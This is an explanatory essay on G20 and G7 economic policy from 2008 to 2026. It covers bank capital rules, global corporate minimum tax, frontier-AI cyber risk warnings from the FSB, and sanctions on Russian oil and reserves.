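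The rules set capital as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, in which a risky loan counts in full and a safer one only in part. Suppose a bank has $100 billion in assets. It holds $24 billion in highly rated government bonds with a weight of zero, $40 billion in mortgages with a weight of 35%, and $36 billion in company loans with a weight of 100%. Its risk-weighted assets are then 0 + 14 + 36 = $50 billion.

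| Minimum for this bank | Basel II | Basel III, with the new buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Common equity, mainly shareholders' money and retained profits | 2%, or $1 billion | 7%, or $3.5 billion |
| Tier 1 capital, which adds other instruments that absorb losses while the bank is running | 4%, or $2 billion | 8.5%, or $4.25 billion |
| Total capital | 8%, or $4 billion | 10.5%, or $5.25 billion |

A loss of $1.25 billion on its loans would wipe out all the common equity the bank needed under the old rules. Under the new ones it would still have $2.25 billion, or 4.5% of its risk-weighted assets, which is the hard minimum. The bank would have used up its 2.5% buffer, so regulators would stop it from paying dividends until it had rebuilt its capital, but it could keep lending.

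The real increase was larger than the rise in the percentages, because the committee also stopped banks from counting some doubtful items as equity. It added a limit on total borrowing that does not depend on the risk weights, and a capital surcharge for the biggest international banks. The FSB and the committee have published a list of 29 or 30 such banks every year since 2011. A 1% surcharge would require the bank in the example to hold another $500 million.

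Governments then had to write the standard into their own law. The United States and the EU both adopted rules in 2013 and began to apply them in 2014. The Basel Committee, which checks whether such rules match its standard, graded the EU "materially non-compliant" in 2014, partly because European law required less capital against loans to small businesses, an exception the EU kept. Even so, the largest international banks raised their common equity from about 7% of risk-weighted assets in 2011 to about 13% by the early 2020s.

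Regulators would probably have raised capital requirements after such a crisis even without the G20 summits. The summits gave them a deadline and brought in the emerging economies, and the deadline may have mattered more.

The last part of Basel III, agreed in 2017, has gone much less well. It deals mainly with large banks that use their own models to calculate risk weights, which can make their assets look safer than they are. If our bank's model put its risk-weighted assets at $30 billion instead of the standard $50 billion, it would need only $2.1 billion in common equity. The 2017 rules set a floor for the modelled figure at 72.5% of the standard one. The floor here is $36.25 billion, so the bank would need about $2.5 billion in common equity.

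Members were supposed to apply these rules from January 2023. The FSB's *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025), an interim report by a group led by the former American regulator Randal Quarles, found that Britain and the United States had not yet done so. Britain has promised to start in 2027. American regulators published a proposal in 2023, which banks fought hard, and later published a new one. Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) pointed out in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* that the new proposal set no deadline. The EU has delayed its rules on trading risk, in effect waiting for the others.

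Money is part of the reason. *Basel III capital hit on G-Sibs jumps sixfold in H2 2025* (Mok, 2026) reported an estimated 1.8% increase in the largest banks' Tier 1 requirements. This is small compared with the first round of reform, but no government wants its own banks to face the increase first. Quarles's group counted 27 mentions of Basel III in G20 communiqués from 2009 to 2024, and expected the whole process to take nearly twenty years.

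Higher capital does not always keep a bank from failing. Credit Suisse met its capital requirements when it collapsed in March 2023, but customers were withdrawing money faster than the bank could replace it. The Swiss government arranged a takeover by UBS, backed by public guarantees, instead of using the procedure for winding up large banks that the FSB had spent years developing. The FSB review nonetheless credits the reforms with preventing a worse crisis that year, which is plausible, since the problems did not spread to most other large banks.

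### Derivatives, trade and votes at the IMF

Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the chance that a company will default. Before 2008, banks traded most of them privately, and regulators had little idea who owed what to whom. The American insurer AIG had sold so much protection against defaults that its failure would have hurt many of the world's largest banks.

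The leaders at Pittsburgh wanted standard contracts to pass through a clearing house by the end of 2012. When two banks trade such a contract, the clearing house becomes the buyer to one and the seller to the other. It collects collateral from both every day, so the failure of one need not bring down the other. Banks must hold more capital against contracts too unusual to clear, and the leaders later asked for collateral on these as well.

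Most members missed the deadline but continued the derivatives reforms. The collateral standard was published in 2013 and its final phase took effect in September 2022, according to BCBS and IOSCO (2025), the committees of banking and securities regulators that wrote it. Markets Media's *FSB Reports on OTC Derivatives Market Reforms* (2022) reported that 18 of the 24 jurisdictions had final capital rules for uncleared trades, three more than the year before. The FSB's 2025 review called the reform largely complete, although regulators could still make more use of the data that firms now have to report.

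In Washington the leaders promised not to raise new barriers to trade or investment for twelve months, but most G20 members broke the promise almost immediately. By March 2009, World Bank economists had counted 47 new measures that restricted trade, and 17 G20 members were among the countries responsible. Russia, for example, raised tariffs on used cars, and India banned Chinese toys. In London the leaders renewed the promise until the end of 2010.

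But the new restrictions affected only roughly 1% of world imports in the first year, and nothing like the tariff war of the 1930s followed. The pledge may have helped officials refuse some requests for protection. It is hard to say how much the G20 added, though, because World Trade Organization rules already capped most tariffs and many companies depended on imported parts.

The promise to give emerging economies more votes at the IMF took longest to fulfill. G20 ministers reached a deal in October 2010, just before the Seoul summit, and the IMF's governors approved it in December. The deal doubled members' quotas, which determine how much they contribute and how many votes they get, and raised China's voting share from about 4% to about 6%. The United States would keep more than 16%, enough to veto major decisions. The Obama administration had pushed for the deal, but Congress did not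 approve it until December 2015, and it took effect in January 2016.

For five years, the US Congress held up a reform that all the G20 leaders had endorsed and that hardly reduced US influence. Meanwhile, China founded a development bank, the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, and Britain, Germany and France joined it. China might have founded the bank anyway, but the delay made it easier to argue for.

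### What stopped the crisis

The political scientist Daniel Drezner argues in *The System Worked* (2014) that international institutions responded effectively to the crisis. World trade and industrial output fell about as fast in the first year as they had after 1929, but recovered within a couple of years instead of falling further. He credits the G20 with helping to co-ordinate stimulus, the IMF with lending more on easier terms, and trade rules with keeping markets open. He also thinks American power held up better than many expected and helped the system work.

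Eric Helleiner, also a political scientist, gives the G20 much less credit in *The Status Quo Crisis* (2014). He argues that governments would have spent more even without the G20, and that the most important international rescue came from the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. European banks had borrowed heavily in dollars, which their own central banks could not create. The Fed lent dollars to foreign central banks in exchange for their currencies, and those central banks lent the dollars to banks that needed them. These "swap lines" covered 14 central banks and reached more than $580 billion in December 2008.

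The timing supports Helleiner's account. The Fed opened the first swap lines in December 2007 and removed the limits on those for the main European central banks and the Bank of Japan in October 2008. China announced its large stimulus on 9 November, days before the G20 leaders met in Washington. The Fed also decided by itself which emerging economies to help. It gave swap lines to Brazil, Mexico, Singapore and South Korea in October 2008, while other governments that wanted one had to seek help from other sources.

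The G20 was most useful to countries without a swap line, which could now turn to an IMF with far more to lend. Mexico had a swap line and also took a $47 billion IMF credit line two weeks after the London summit, but it never drew on the IMF credit. Central banks, above all the Fed, probably did most to stop the panic. The G20 made the rescue less dependent on American decisions, and then did more for regulation than for the recovery.

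Helleiner is also sceptical about how much the reforms changed. At the London summit Gordon Brown, the British prime minister, said that "the old Washington Consensus is over", meaning the free-market policies that the IMF had long promoted (Devex's *Summit to save the world pledges $850B for IFIs*). But the dollar remained the dominant international currency, and the FSB had little more power than the forum it replaced. Helleiner seems too pessimistic about bank capital, since large banks now hold much more of it.

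### Why the co-operation faded

By 2010 the members no longer had the same problem. China was growing by about 10% a year, American unemployment was above 9%, and Greece had lost the confidence of its lenders. At Toronto in June, the rich members promised to halve their budget deficits by 2013. Germany and Britain wanted this, and the Obama administration accepted it while warning against cutting too soon.

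The Seoul summit in November 2010 went worse. A week earlier the Fed had announced it would buy another $600 billion in government bonds to revive the American economy. German, Chinese and Brazilian officials complained that this would push down the dollar and send money flooding into other countries. The United States had proposed limiting trade surpluses and deficits to 4% of GDP, but China and Germany, which had large surpluses, would not accept a numerical limit. The leaders settled for agreeing to work out guidelines later. In 2026 France was still trying to get a common diagnosis of the imbalances.

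During the panic, each government had gained from its neighbours' spending and lost nothing by spending too. Afterwards, policies that helped one member often harmed another. Fear had also made legislators willing to confront the banks. Quarles's group found that members had most fully carried out the rules agreed soon after the crisis, and suggested that this might be because the crisis was still recent when they were agreed. Company tax was the main area in which the G20 later achieved anything as ambitious.

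### The Board and AI

Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, became chair of the FSB on 1 July 2025. His *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, 2025) listed better detection of risks among his priorities. In an October letter (FSB, 2025), he told ministers that the FSB would shift from writing policies to checking that members carried them out, and that the will to carry them out might be weakening. He also admitted that the G20's plan for cheaper and faster international payments would miss its 2027 targets. In another FSB letter a month later, he told G20 leaders that recent shocks had "not caused a loss of financial stability".

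In 2025 Bailey described the monitoring of AI in finance as still at an early stage. New models made the subject urgent within a year. At its June 2026 meeting, the FSB (2026) discussed how frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, could sharply increase cyber risks. Members also worried that banks might introduce new faults by rushing to patch their software.

Bailey took the warning to the G20 on 31 August 2026, before its finance ministers met in Asheville, North Carolina. He wrote that frontier AI could change the "speed, scale and economics of cyber risk" (quoted in Euronews, *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns*, 2026). He was particularly concerned that many financial firms rely on the same few technology suppliers. If attackers used AI to find a flaw in a cloud service before its owner could fix it, dozens of banks might be unable to make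 payments on the same morning. Customers of healthy banks might then start to withdraw their money too.

He therefore asked firms and their suppliers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms" (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*). He also asked governments to make the safe release of models a priority. He warned that G20 countries lack systems for managing the deployment of advanced models (The Express Tribune, 2026, *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability, watchdog says*).

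The second request is hard for the FSB to pursue. Its members supervise banks, insurers and markets, and few have authority over companies that develop AI. They can tell a bank to test its backups or keep a second supplier. At the request of the American G20 presidency, the FSB has also drafted sound practices for financial firms that use AI. Other ministries decide whether a model is safe to release, if their government has assigned that job to anyone.

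The United States also wanted no new international bodies for the purpose, although some researchers have proposed one modelled on the FSB. In the same week as Bailey's letter, a White House official said that Washington would ask the G20 not to create any, according to *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026). Asking the FSB for advice on AI in banks does not strictly contradict opposing an AI regulator, but the FSB is left to warn about models that it cannot examine.

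Bailey wrote to the ministers again in October, before their meeting in Bangkok. The risks he raised included AI, private credit and volatile government bonds, according to *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026). By the end of November the FSB had sent the G20 a series of reports on AI, stablecoins (digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value) and ways to modernise financial rules, according to *Q&A* (Wood, 2026), an interview with the FSB's secretary general, John Schindler.

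## Taxing multinational and digital companies, 2012 to 2026

As the financial crisis eased, the G20 took up the low taxes that many multinational companies paid, a subject that appealed to governments short of money. At Los Cabos, Mexico, in June 2012, the leaders mentioned "the need to prevent base erosion and profit shifting" (BEPS), according to the declaration published by the White House. BEPS means arranging a company's affairs so that its profits appear in low-tax countries instead of where it earns them.

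Suppose an American software company sells €100 million of subscriptions a year through a subsidiary in France. The French subsidiary pays €90 million in royalties to another subsidiary, on a low-tax island, that owns the rights to the software. France can tax only what remains after the royalties and local costs. The OECD's *Background Brief Inclusive Framework on BEPS* (2017) put the worldwide loss of tax revenue from tax avoidance by multinationals at $100–240 billion a year, which it called a conservative estimate.

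Under rules from the 1920s, a country could generally tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company had a physical presence there, such as an office. But a digital company such as a search engine can sell advertising to French shops without an office or subsidiary in France. In 2019 France introduced a 3% tax on large companies' revenue from certain digital services, and Britain followed in 2020 with a 2% tax.

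More than a dozen countries now have digital services taxes, according to Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026). The taxes typically apply only to the largest technology companies, such as Meta, Alphabet and Amazon, all of them American. Few companies from the taxing countries are that big, though their governments can argue that the taxes would apply to any company of that size. The United States called the French tax discriminatory and threatened tariffs on French wine and handbags.

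### Fifteen actions

At St Petersburg in September 2013, the G20 leaders endorsed an OECD plan with 15 actions against profit shifting. The OECD had the tax experts, but China, India, Brazil and several other G20 countries were not members, so the G20 (2013) arranged for them to join the project "on an equal footing". The leaders wanted results within two years. They also agreed that countries should tax profits where companies do the work and create value (FM Magazine, *G20 leaders call for automatic exchange of information to fight tax avoidance*).

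The negotiators met the deadline, and the leaders endorsed the results at Antalya in November 2015. Most of the measures were recommendations or revisions of existing guidance, but four became minimum standards with peer review. One requires the largest multinationals to report their profits, taxes and staff in each country to the tax authorities. These reports help inspectors identify arrangements to investigate, such as a company reporting €2 billion in profit on an island where it has six employees.

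Some of the other measures required changes to bilateral tax treaties. The need to renegotiate air service treaties had held back the G7's hijacking declaration. This time, governments wrote a single treaty that could amend many others. Each signatory lists the tax treaties it wants to change, and the changes apply to a treaty if both partners have listed it. About 100 governments have signed.

The project did much less about the digital economy, although this was the subject of Action 1. The experts considered several options and recommended none.

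At Antalya the leaders also asked the OECD to open the work to other countries. The resulting body, the Inclusive Framework, first met in Kyoto in mid-2016 and had 94 members by January 2017. To join, a government had to commit to the whole 2015 package and pay an annual fee, which an OECD leaflet from around 2018 gave as €20,800. Developing countries paid less. Members make decisions by consensus. The Financial Stability Board, by contrast, consults countries outside its membership but does not include them in its decisions.

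### The bargain of 2021

The Inclusive Framework then negotiated two reforms, a minimum tax on multinationals and a plan to divide the right to tax the largest ones among countries. The Biden administration wanted to raise American corporate taxes without driving profits abroad and to get other countries to drop their digital services taxes. European governments wanted to tax more of the profits that American technology companies made from their citizens.

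The G7 finance ministers agreed in London in June 2021 to support a minimum corporate tax rate of at least 15% and new taxing rights for the countries where the largest multinationals have their customers. In October, more than 135 members of the Inclusive Framework agreed to a fuller version, according to the OECD, and the G20 leaders endorsed it in Rome. Ireland, which had a 12.5% rate, joined after negotiators removed the words "at least". Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and Sri Lanka did not join.

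The minimum tax covers groups with annual revenue of €750 million or more. If a German group's subsidiary in another country makes €100 million in profit and pays €5 million in tax, its 5% rate is ten percentage points below the 15% minimum.

The rules exempt a small return on real activity, so the group owes the extra 10% on only part of the profit. From 2033 the exemption will be 5% of wages plus 5% of the value of assets such as buildings and machines, and until then the percentages are higher. At the 5% rate, if the subsidiary pays €40 million in wages and has €60 million in such assets, the exemption is €5 million. The top-up tax is then 10% of €95 million, or €9.5 million.

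Three rules determine which government collects the global minimum tax. Digital Policy Alert's *G7 countries adopted agreement on global minimum tax* explains the two rules that apply outside the low-tax country.

| Rule | Who collects the €9.5 million | Does it apply to US-headed groups from 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic top-up tax | The low-tax country, if it has passed such a tax | Yes |
| Income inclusion rule | Germany, where the parent company is, if the low-tax country does not collect | No |
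| Undertaxed profits rule | Other countries where the group operates, if neither of the above collects | No |

The low-tax country might as well collect the €9.5 million itself, because the company will otherwise pay it to Germany. Ireland, Switzerland, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates all introduced domestic top-up taxes. By March 2025 the Inclusive Framework's register listed 30 such taxes and 29 income inclusion rules, according to RegFollower, a tax news service. The Financial Action Task Force had relied on banks' caution to put pressure on outsiders. The minimum tax gave outsiders a simpler reason to comply, because other countries would collect the revenue if they did not.

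### Why the reallocation plan failed

The plan to share taxing rights applied to groups with more than €20 billion in revenue and a profit margin above 10%, about 100 in all. The countries where their customers were would be able to tax a quarter of the profit above that margin.

Suppose a technology company has €50 billion in revenue and €15 billion in profit. A 10% margin would be €5 billion, so the other €10 billion counts as excess, and the countries where its customers are could tax a quarter of that, or €2.5 billion. A country with 4% of the sales could tax €100 million and, at a rate of 25%, would collect €25 million.

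Governments could introduce the minimum tax by passing their own laws, but they needed a treaty to reallocate taxing rights. In July 2023, 138 members of the Inclusive Framework agreed on a set of measures that included the treaty, according to Orbitax's *BEPS Inclusive Framework Members Agree on Package of Deliverables*. The treaty could take effect only if the countries that were home to most of the affected multinationals ratified it, and in practice these had to include the United States. Two-thirds of the US Senate would have had to approve a treaty that gave other countries more tax from American companies. This was never likely, and the treaty did not open for signature.

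### The exemption for American groups

Congress never adopted the minimum tax rules either. On his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, President Donald Trump signed a memorandum declaring that the global tax deal had no force in the United States unless Congress acted. He also ordered the Treasury to prepare measures against countries whose taxes unfairly targeted American companies.

Republicans in the House of Representatives then added a provision, section 899, to a large budget bill. It would have raised American taxes by five percentage points a year, up to a limit, on investors and companies from countries with digital services taxes or the undertaxed profits rule. Critics called it the "revenge tax" (Meijburg, *G7 Statement on global minimum taxes*, 2025). It was a serious threat to European pension funds and manufacturers with large American investments.

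The G7 settled the dispute on 28 June 2025 by accepting that the new system would "fully exclude" American-headed groups from both the income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rule (G7, 2025). In the same statement, its members called the removal of section 899 "crucial", and Congress left the section out of the final law. On 29 June Canada, which held the G7 presidency, dropped its digital services tax because Trump had broken off trade talks over it.

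The official reason for the exemption was that the United States already had a minimum tax on its companies' foreign profits. But that tax depends on a company's average rate across countries. If an American group makes €100 million in a country where it pays 5% and €100 million where it pays 25%, its average rate is 15%. It will usually owe nothing more at home, because the American tax stops applying at an average of about 14%. Under the international rules, it would still owe a top-up tax on its profits in the low-tax country. Both systems stop a company from paying almost nothing everywhere, but the American one lets high taxes in one country offset low taxes in another.

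The Inclusive Framework, which then had 147 members, adopted the exemption on 5 January 2026 in a "side-by-side" package. Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026) describes the package as implementing the G7 deal. Any country with suitable tax laws can qualify, but only the United States did on that date, according to RSM, an accounting network. PwC's *OECD publishes Pillar Two Side-by-Side System* (2026) describes a narrower exemption for groups whose home country has an eligible domestic tax system but not an eligible worldwide one.

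In return, the other members got a renewed promise that domestic top-up taxes would take priority, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax*. American groups still have to file the returns, as the accounting firm Grant Thornton points out, and the package does not change what they owe for 2024 and 2025.

The other six G7 members probably made a reasonable trade. They avoided a tax on their investors, and low-tax countries can still collect from American subsidiaries. But the exemption weakened the incentive that had led countries to adopt the minimum tax. A low-tax country that wants American investment can now repeal its domestic top-up tax, and no other government will collect the money from American-headed groups. A German competitor operating there would still owe the tax in Germany. The package provides for a review of such effects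 by 2029, which the OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* (2026) calls an "evidence-based stocktake".

### What remains in force

The minimum tax still raises money. Ireland's deputy prime minister, Simon Harris, expects €5 billion from it in 2027 and €3 billion a year over the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). Enforcement is harder for countries new to the rules. Indonesia's tax office identified 22,662 taxpayers who appeared to be covered, but only 25% had complied by October 2026, according to CNN Indonesia's *DJP Catat 22 Ribu Wajib Pajak Masuk Cakupan Pajak Minimum Global* (2026). Tax authorities planned to start exchanging minimum-tax returns in December 2026, according to IBFD's *OECD Issues Tax Report to G20 Finance Ministers, Central Bank Governors*.

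The older reporting standard has lasted too. The OECD's *Country-by-Country Reporting* (2026), the ninth annual review, covers 142 jurisdictions. It is less clear that the 2015 measures reduced profit shifting. The economists Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman estimated that multinationals booked about 37% of their foreign profits in tax havens throughout 2015–2019. Several of the measures had only just taken effect by then, and the minimum tax did not yet exist, so the estimate is weak evidence about the current system.

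The members are almost back where they started on taxing digital companies. The G20 asked for options in 2013. In May 2026 the G7 finance ministers hoped for a "shared understanding of challenges" by the end of the year, according to Bloomberg Tax's *G7 Expects OECD Progress Report on Digital Tax Talks by Year-End* (2026). Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy* reports that the Inclusive Framework's members asked the OECD in October for a plan to continue the work.

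The United States has gone back to threatening tariffs. On 26 June 2026, Trump promised an immediate 100% tariff on all goods from any country that imposed a digital services tax on American companies. His legal power to do so was uncertain because the Supreme Court had struck down his emergency tariffs in February. Britain nevertheless signalled in August that it might reconsider its tax (Ventura, 2026, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*).

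### Developing countries and the UN treaty

Developing countries complain that they joined the project after others had made the main choices. In 2013 the G20 leaders discussed them mostly as recipients of technical help. OECD and G20 countries had already agreed on the 2015 package when the Inclusive Framework opened. Kluwer International Tax Blog's *The 11th Meeting of the Inclusive Framework on BEPS* (2021) points out that the OECD and the G20 also set the conditions for joining. In the later deals too, the G7 settled the outline first, in June 2021 and June 2025, and the Inclusive Framework adopted it within months.

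Joining the Inclusive Framework was voluntary, and every member can object to a decision. But a small tax ministry may not have the staff to follow several working groups in Paris, and it will find it hard to oppose a deal that the largest economies have already made.

The minimum tax also does less for many poor countries than for tax havens. Kenya taxes company profits at 30%. If a multinational moves profits from Kenya to an island where it pays 5%, the island can now collect another 10%, but Kenya collects nothing. The country gains only if the company decides to leave its profits in Kenya because the difference in rates is now smaller. African tax officials had asked for a minimum of at least 20%, which would have made that more likely.

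In 2022 the African Group at the United Nations, led by Nigeria, won a resolution that opened the way for a UN tax convention. Bajpai (2026) reports in *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained* that only eight countries voted against the terms of reference, including Canada, Japan, Britain and the United States. France, Germany and Italy abstained. Besides the convention, the negotiators are writing two protocols, one on disputes and one on cross-border services, including digital ones. They are meeting in Nairobi until 10 December 2026 and plan to send final texts to the General Assembly in September 2027.

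The UN talks have a better claim to input legitimacy, because every country could take part from the start. They can decide by majority vote, so the United States cannot block a text. But the United States has announced that it will reject the outcome, and most of the companies the digital protocol would affect are based there.

A UN tax convention could still help governments coordinate taxes on these companies, and some states support a duty to renegotiate existing tax treaties to match it, according to Law360's *Nations Defend UN Tax Pact Requiring Treaty Renegotiations*. Most African countries have no income tax treaty with the United States, so they can already tax American digital services under their own laws. The greater risk for them is an American tariff, which a UN convention would not prevent.

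## Sanctions, export controls and rules for cyberspace, 2014 to 2026

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the G7 had been meeting without it for eight years. Its members could plan sanctions inside the group, and within a year they had frozen Russia's central-bank reserves, stopped selling it advanced technology and tried to limit the price of its oil. The G20 could not do the same because Russia was still a member, and China, India, Brazil and most other emerging economies refused to join the sanctions. G20 leaders kept meeting, but they could publish only statements that Russia would accept.

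### The frozen reserves and the $50 billion loan

On 26 February 2022, two days after Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States, Canada and the European members of the G7 promised to stop Russia's central bank from using its foreign reserves. Japan soon joined them. Together they could freeze about $300 billion, roughly half of Russia's reserves. Russia had prepared for American sanctions by cutting its dollar holdings to about a sixth of the total, but it had put much of the money into euros, pounds and yen, so a joint freeze could block far more than an American one.

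Russia still owns its frozen assets. Euroclear, a securities depository in Belgium, holds about $210 billion of them, according to Kyiv Post. As the bonds Russia holds mature, the borrowers repay them in cash, which Russia cannot withdraw. Euroclear invests the cash and earns interest. In 2024 the EU decided that these "extraordinary profits" did not belong to Russia.

The profits came to a few billion euros a year, and Ukraine needed much more than that quickly. At the Apulia summit in June 2024, the G7 leaders agreed to lend it $50 billion, to be repaid from future profits. According to *The G7 Summit* (Jędrysiak, Matuszak and Wiśniewska, 2024), each lender's share was to reflect the size of its economy. Under the final terms (G7 Finance Ministers, 2024), the United States and the EU each lent about $20 billion, and Canada lent slightly more than Japan, even though Japan's economy is almost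 twice as big.

The lenders receive at least 95% of the profits, in two payments a year, divided in proportion to how much each promised. If a payment came to €2 billion, the United States would get about €800 million. The loans run for at least 30 years. If the lenders charged 3% interest on the whole €45 billion and received €4 billion a year, they would have their money back in about 14 years. If the profits fell below €1.35 billion a year, they would not cover that interest, and the lenders could add the unpaid part to the debt.

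Most of the risk falls on the lenders, since Ukraine would owe the remaining balance only if a peace settlement made Russia pay for the damage. The lenders therefore had to be confident that the assets would stay frozen. EU sanctions lapse every six months unless all the member states renew them, so one government could have ended the freeze. In December 2025 the EU froze the assets indefinitely, using a procedure that required only a majority vote. Its members could not agree to lend Ukraine the assets themselves, because Belgium feared having to pay if Russia sued, so the EU borrowed €90 billion for Ukraine instead.

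Ukraine had received about $45 billion of the G7 loan by April 2026, according to UNN's *Ministry of Finance*. It had received close to $50 billion by October, according to *G7 передали Украине почти 50 миллиардов долларов за счет активов России* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency РИА Новости. The loan supplied 70% of Ukraine's outside budget support in 2025. The American share was safe from a change of policy because the Biden administration had paid all $20 billion into a World Bank fund in December 2024, a month before Donald Trump returned to office.

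### Chips for missiles

From February 2022 the United States required a licence to sell Russia many chips, computers and aircraft parts, including those that foreign companies made with American software or equipment. The same legal device, applying US export controls to foreign-made goods, had divided the allies over the Siberian pipeline in 1982. This time the United States exempted countries that adopted similar controls, so their companies dealt with their own governments rather than Washington. Almost 40 economies took part, including Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips and belongs to neither the G7 nor the G20.

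The United States, the EU, Japan and Britain also drew up a common list of 50 product codes, ranked by how much Russia's arms industry needed them. Ordinary chips came first, because Ukrainian investigators kept finding them in the wreckage of missiles and drones. Such chips are hard to control because the manufacturer may never learn where they end up. It may sell a microcontroller worth a few dollars to a distributor, who sells it to a trader in Hong Kong, who ships it to Moscow.

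The controls have raised the price Russia pays for these battlefield goods more than they have reduced its supply. Researchers at the Kyiv School of Economics estimated that Russia's imports of the goods in the first ten months of 2023 were only about 10% lower than before the sanctions. Economists at the Bank of Finland found that Chinese exporters raised their prices for controlled goods by 87% for Russian customers between 2021 and 2024, and by 9% for everyone else.

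The G7, a group of large economies, was less suitable for controlling sales of chip-making machines to China because it lacks two of the most important suppliers in the chip industry, the Netherlands and Taiwan. The seven governments that negotiated the missile regime in the 1980s happened to include the main Western suppliers of missile technology. Most chip-making machines come from American, Japanese and Dutch companies, and the governments of those three countries reached a separate, unpublished agreement in January 2023.

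### How the oil price cap works

In 2022 the EU planned to ban European companies from shipping or insuring Russian oil. The Biden administration feared that this would take too much oil off the market and raise prices everywhere. It persuaded the Europeans to allow these services for oil sold at or below a set price, according to Liboreiro's *Sanction in limbo* (2026). The G7, the EU and Australia capped crude oil at $60 a barrel from 5 December 2022. In February 2023 they added caps of $100 for expensive refined products and $45 for cheap ones. They chose prices above the cost of production so that Russia would still want to export, according to Brookings' *Stiffening European sanctions against the Russian oil trade*.

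The coalition could hope to influence Russia's prices because its companies provided so many of the services. An oil spill can cost a shipowner billions of dollars, and most ports turn away tankers without liability insurance. A group of mutual insurers, many of them in London, covers 90% of the world's ships, according to Insurance Journal (2022).

The insurer of a ship carrying Russian oil does not know what the trader paid for the oil, so companies use attestations, which are written promises that the price will not exceed the cap. Cargo owners, charterers and shipowners give these promises to one another and to their insurers, according to GrECo's *The Price Cap on Russian Oil*. Hart Energy's *Russia Poised Largely Skirt New G7 Oil Price Cap* reports that the companies keep the documents themselves and that there is no central registry. Governments can ask for the documents later, but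 nobody has to check the price before the ship sails.

On 12 November 2025, Urals, Russia's main type of crude, traded at $45.35 a barrel at the Black Sea port of Novorossiysk, according to gCaptain. At that price, a cargo of 700,000 barrels was worth about $31.7 million. A Greek tanker owner could carry it legally because the price was below the lowest cap at the time, $47.60.

Now suppose that the market price rises to $70 and the European cap is $44.10. To use the same ship, the seller would have to accept $25.90 a barrel less than the market price, giving up $18.1 million on the cargo. If the seller can hire a tanker from outside the coalition for an extra $10 a barrel, or $7 million, it keeps $11.1 million that the cap was meant to take away. The cap therefore works best when Russia has few other ships to use.

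G7 members have had different price caps on Russian oil since September 2025. *Seaborne trade in Russian oil under G7 price cap* (Lin, 2026) gives the caps on 9 November 2026 as $44.10 a barrel for the EU, Britain and Canada, $47.60 for Japan and $60 for the United States.

| Price of a barrel of Russian crude | Whose companies may ship or insure it |
|---|---|
| $42 | EU, Britain, Canada, Japan, United States |
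| $46 | Japan, United States |
| $55 | United States |
| $70 | None of them |

The American limit matters less than the table suggests, because most of the insurers are in Europe and follow the lower cap. Shipping companies tend to carry less Russian crude when its price is above the cap. Oil became much more expensive after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The share of Russian crude on tankers linked to the G7 and its allies fell from 29.2% in February to 20.3% in March, according to S&P Global, a market data company. In early July, Urals fell below the European cap, and the share that month rose to its highest in a year (Lin, 2026). Most of these companies therefore seem to obey the rule, often by leaving the trade to others.

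### The shadow fleet

The other tankers are mainly the "shadow fleet", ageing ships with obscure owners and no Western insurance. In its first months the cap helped to push down the price of Russian oil while export volumes stayed steady. FREE Policy Briefs' *G7 price cap* attributes the cap's later loss of effect to this fleet and to fraudulent paperwork. In April 2024 the insurers' association called the cap "increasingly unenforceable" and warned that extra duties for its members would drive more trade to their rivals, according to Insurance Journal's *Key Insurer Says Russia Oil Price Cap Increasingly Unenforceable* (2024). Insurers had an interest in lighter duties, but shipping data support their claim. *An update on Europe's Russia sanctions* (Brooks and Harris, 2026) reports that tankers with non-Western or unknown owners made up about 25% of the tanker capacity leaving Russia's Baltic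 ports early in the war and 70% by 2025.

The effect on Russia's income is harder to measure. In the fourth year of the war, Russia's crude export volume was still 6% above the pre-invasion level, though its revenue was lower, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Despite 2025 drop, Russian oil exports still exceed pre-war levels, report shows* (2026). That fits the original aim of keeping the oil flowing while Russia earned less, but world oil prices had also fallen since 2022. The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, a Finnish think tank that favours tougher sanctions, calculated in *September 2025 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions* (2025) that full enforcement of the $47.60 cap would have cut Russia's oil revenue in September 2025 by another 17%, or €1.53 billion. That presumably holds only if Russia keeps exporting as much at the lower price, which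 it might refuse to do.

Governments have tried to deal with the shadow fleet by sanctioning individual tankers. By July 2026 the EU had listed 671 and Britain 621. But sanctioned tankers often keep operating, and in August 2026 they carried 52% of Russia's seaborne oil, according to CREA's *August 2026 monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions* (2026).

### Gaps between the allies

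Brooks and Harris found that ships reduce their activity much more after an American listing than after a European one. They think the threat of secondary sanctions may explain the difference. A Chinese port or an Indian refinery that deals with a ship on the American list risks losing access to the dollar system, and Europe has no equivalent threat. The Biden administration listed 216 tankers, more than the EU and Britain together at the time. The Trump administration has added none and would have to list another 518 to match the Europeans.

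In October 2025 the Trump administration imposed strong sanctions on Rosneft and Lukoil, which together produce about half of Russia's oil, according to BOFIT's *New sanctions reduce export price of Russian oil* (2025). Three weeks later the price of Urals was $45.35, the figure used in the tanker example and the lowest since March 2023. Russia's daily income from fossil fuels fell that November to its lowest since the invasion, according to Raghunandan and Katinas (2025), in *November 2025 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions*. The United States, acting largely through its own law, probably did more to lower Russia's oil price in those weeks than the common cap had done in the previous year. It then undid much of the effect when the war with Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz and it issued waivers that let countries buy Russian oil already at sea.

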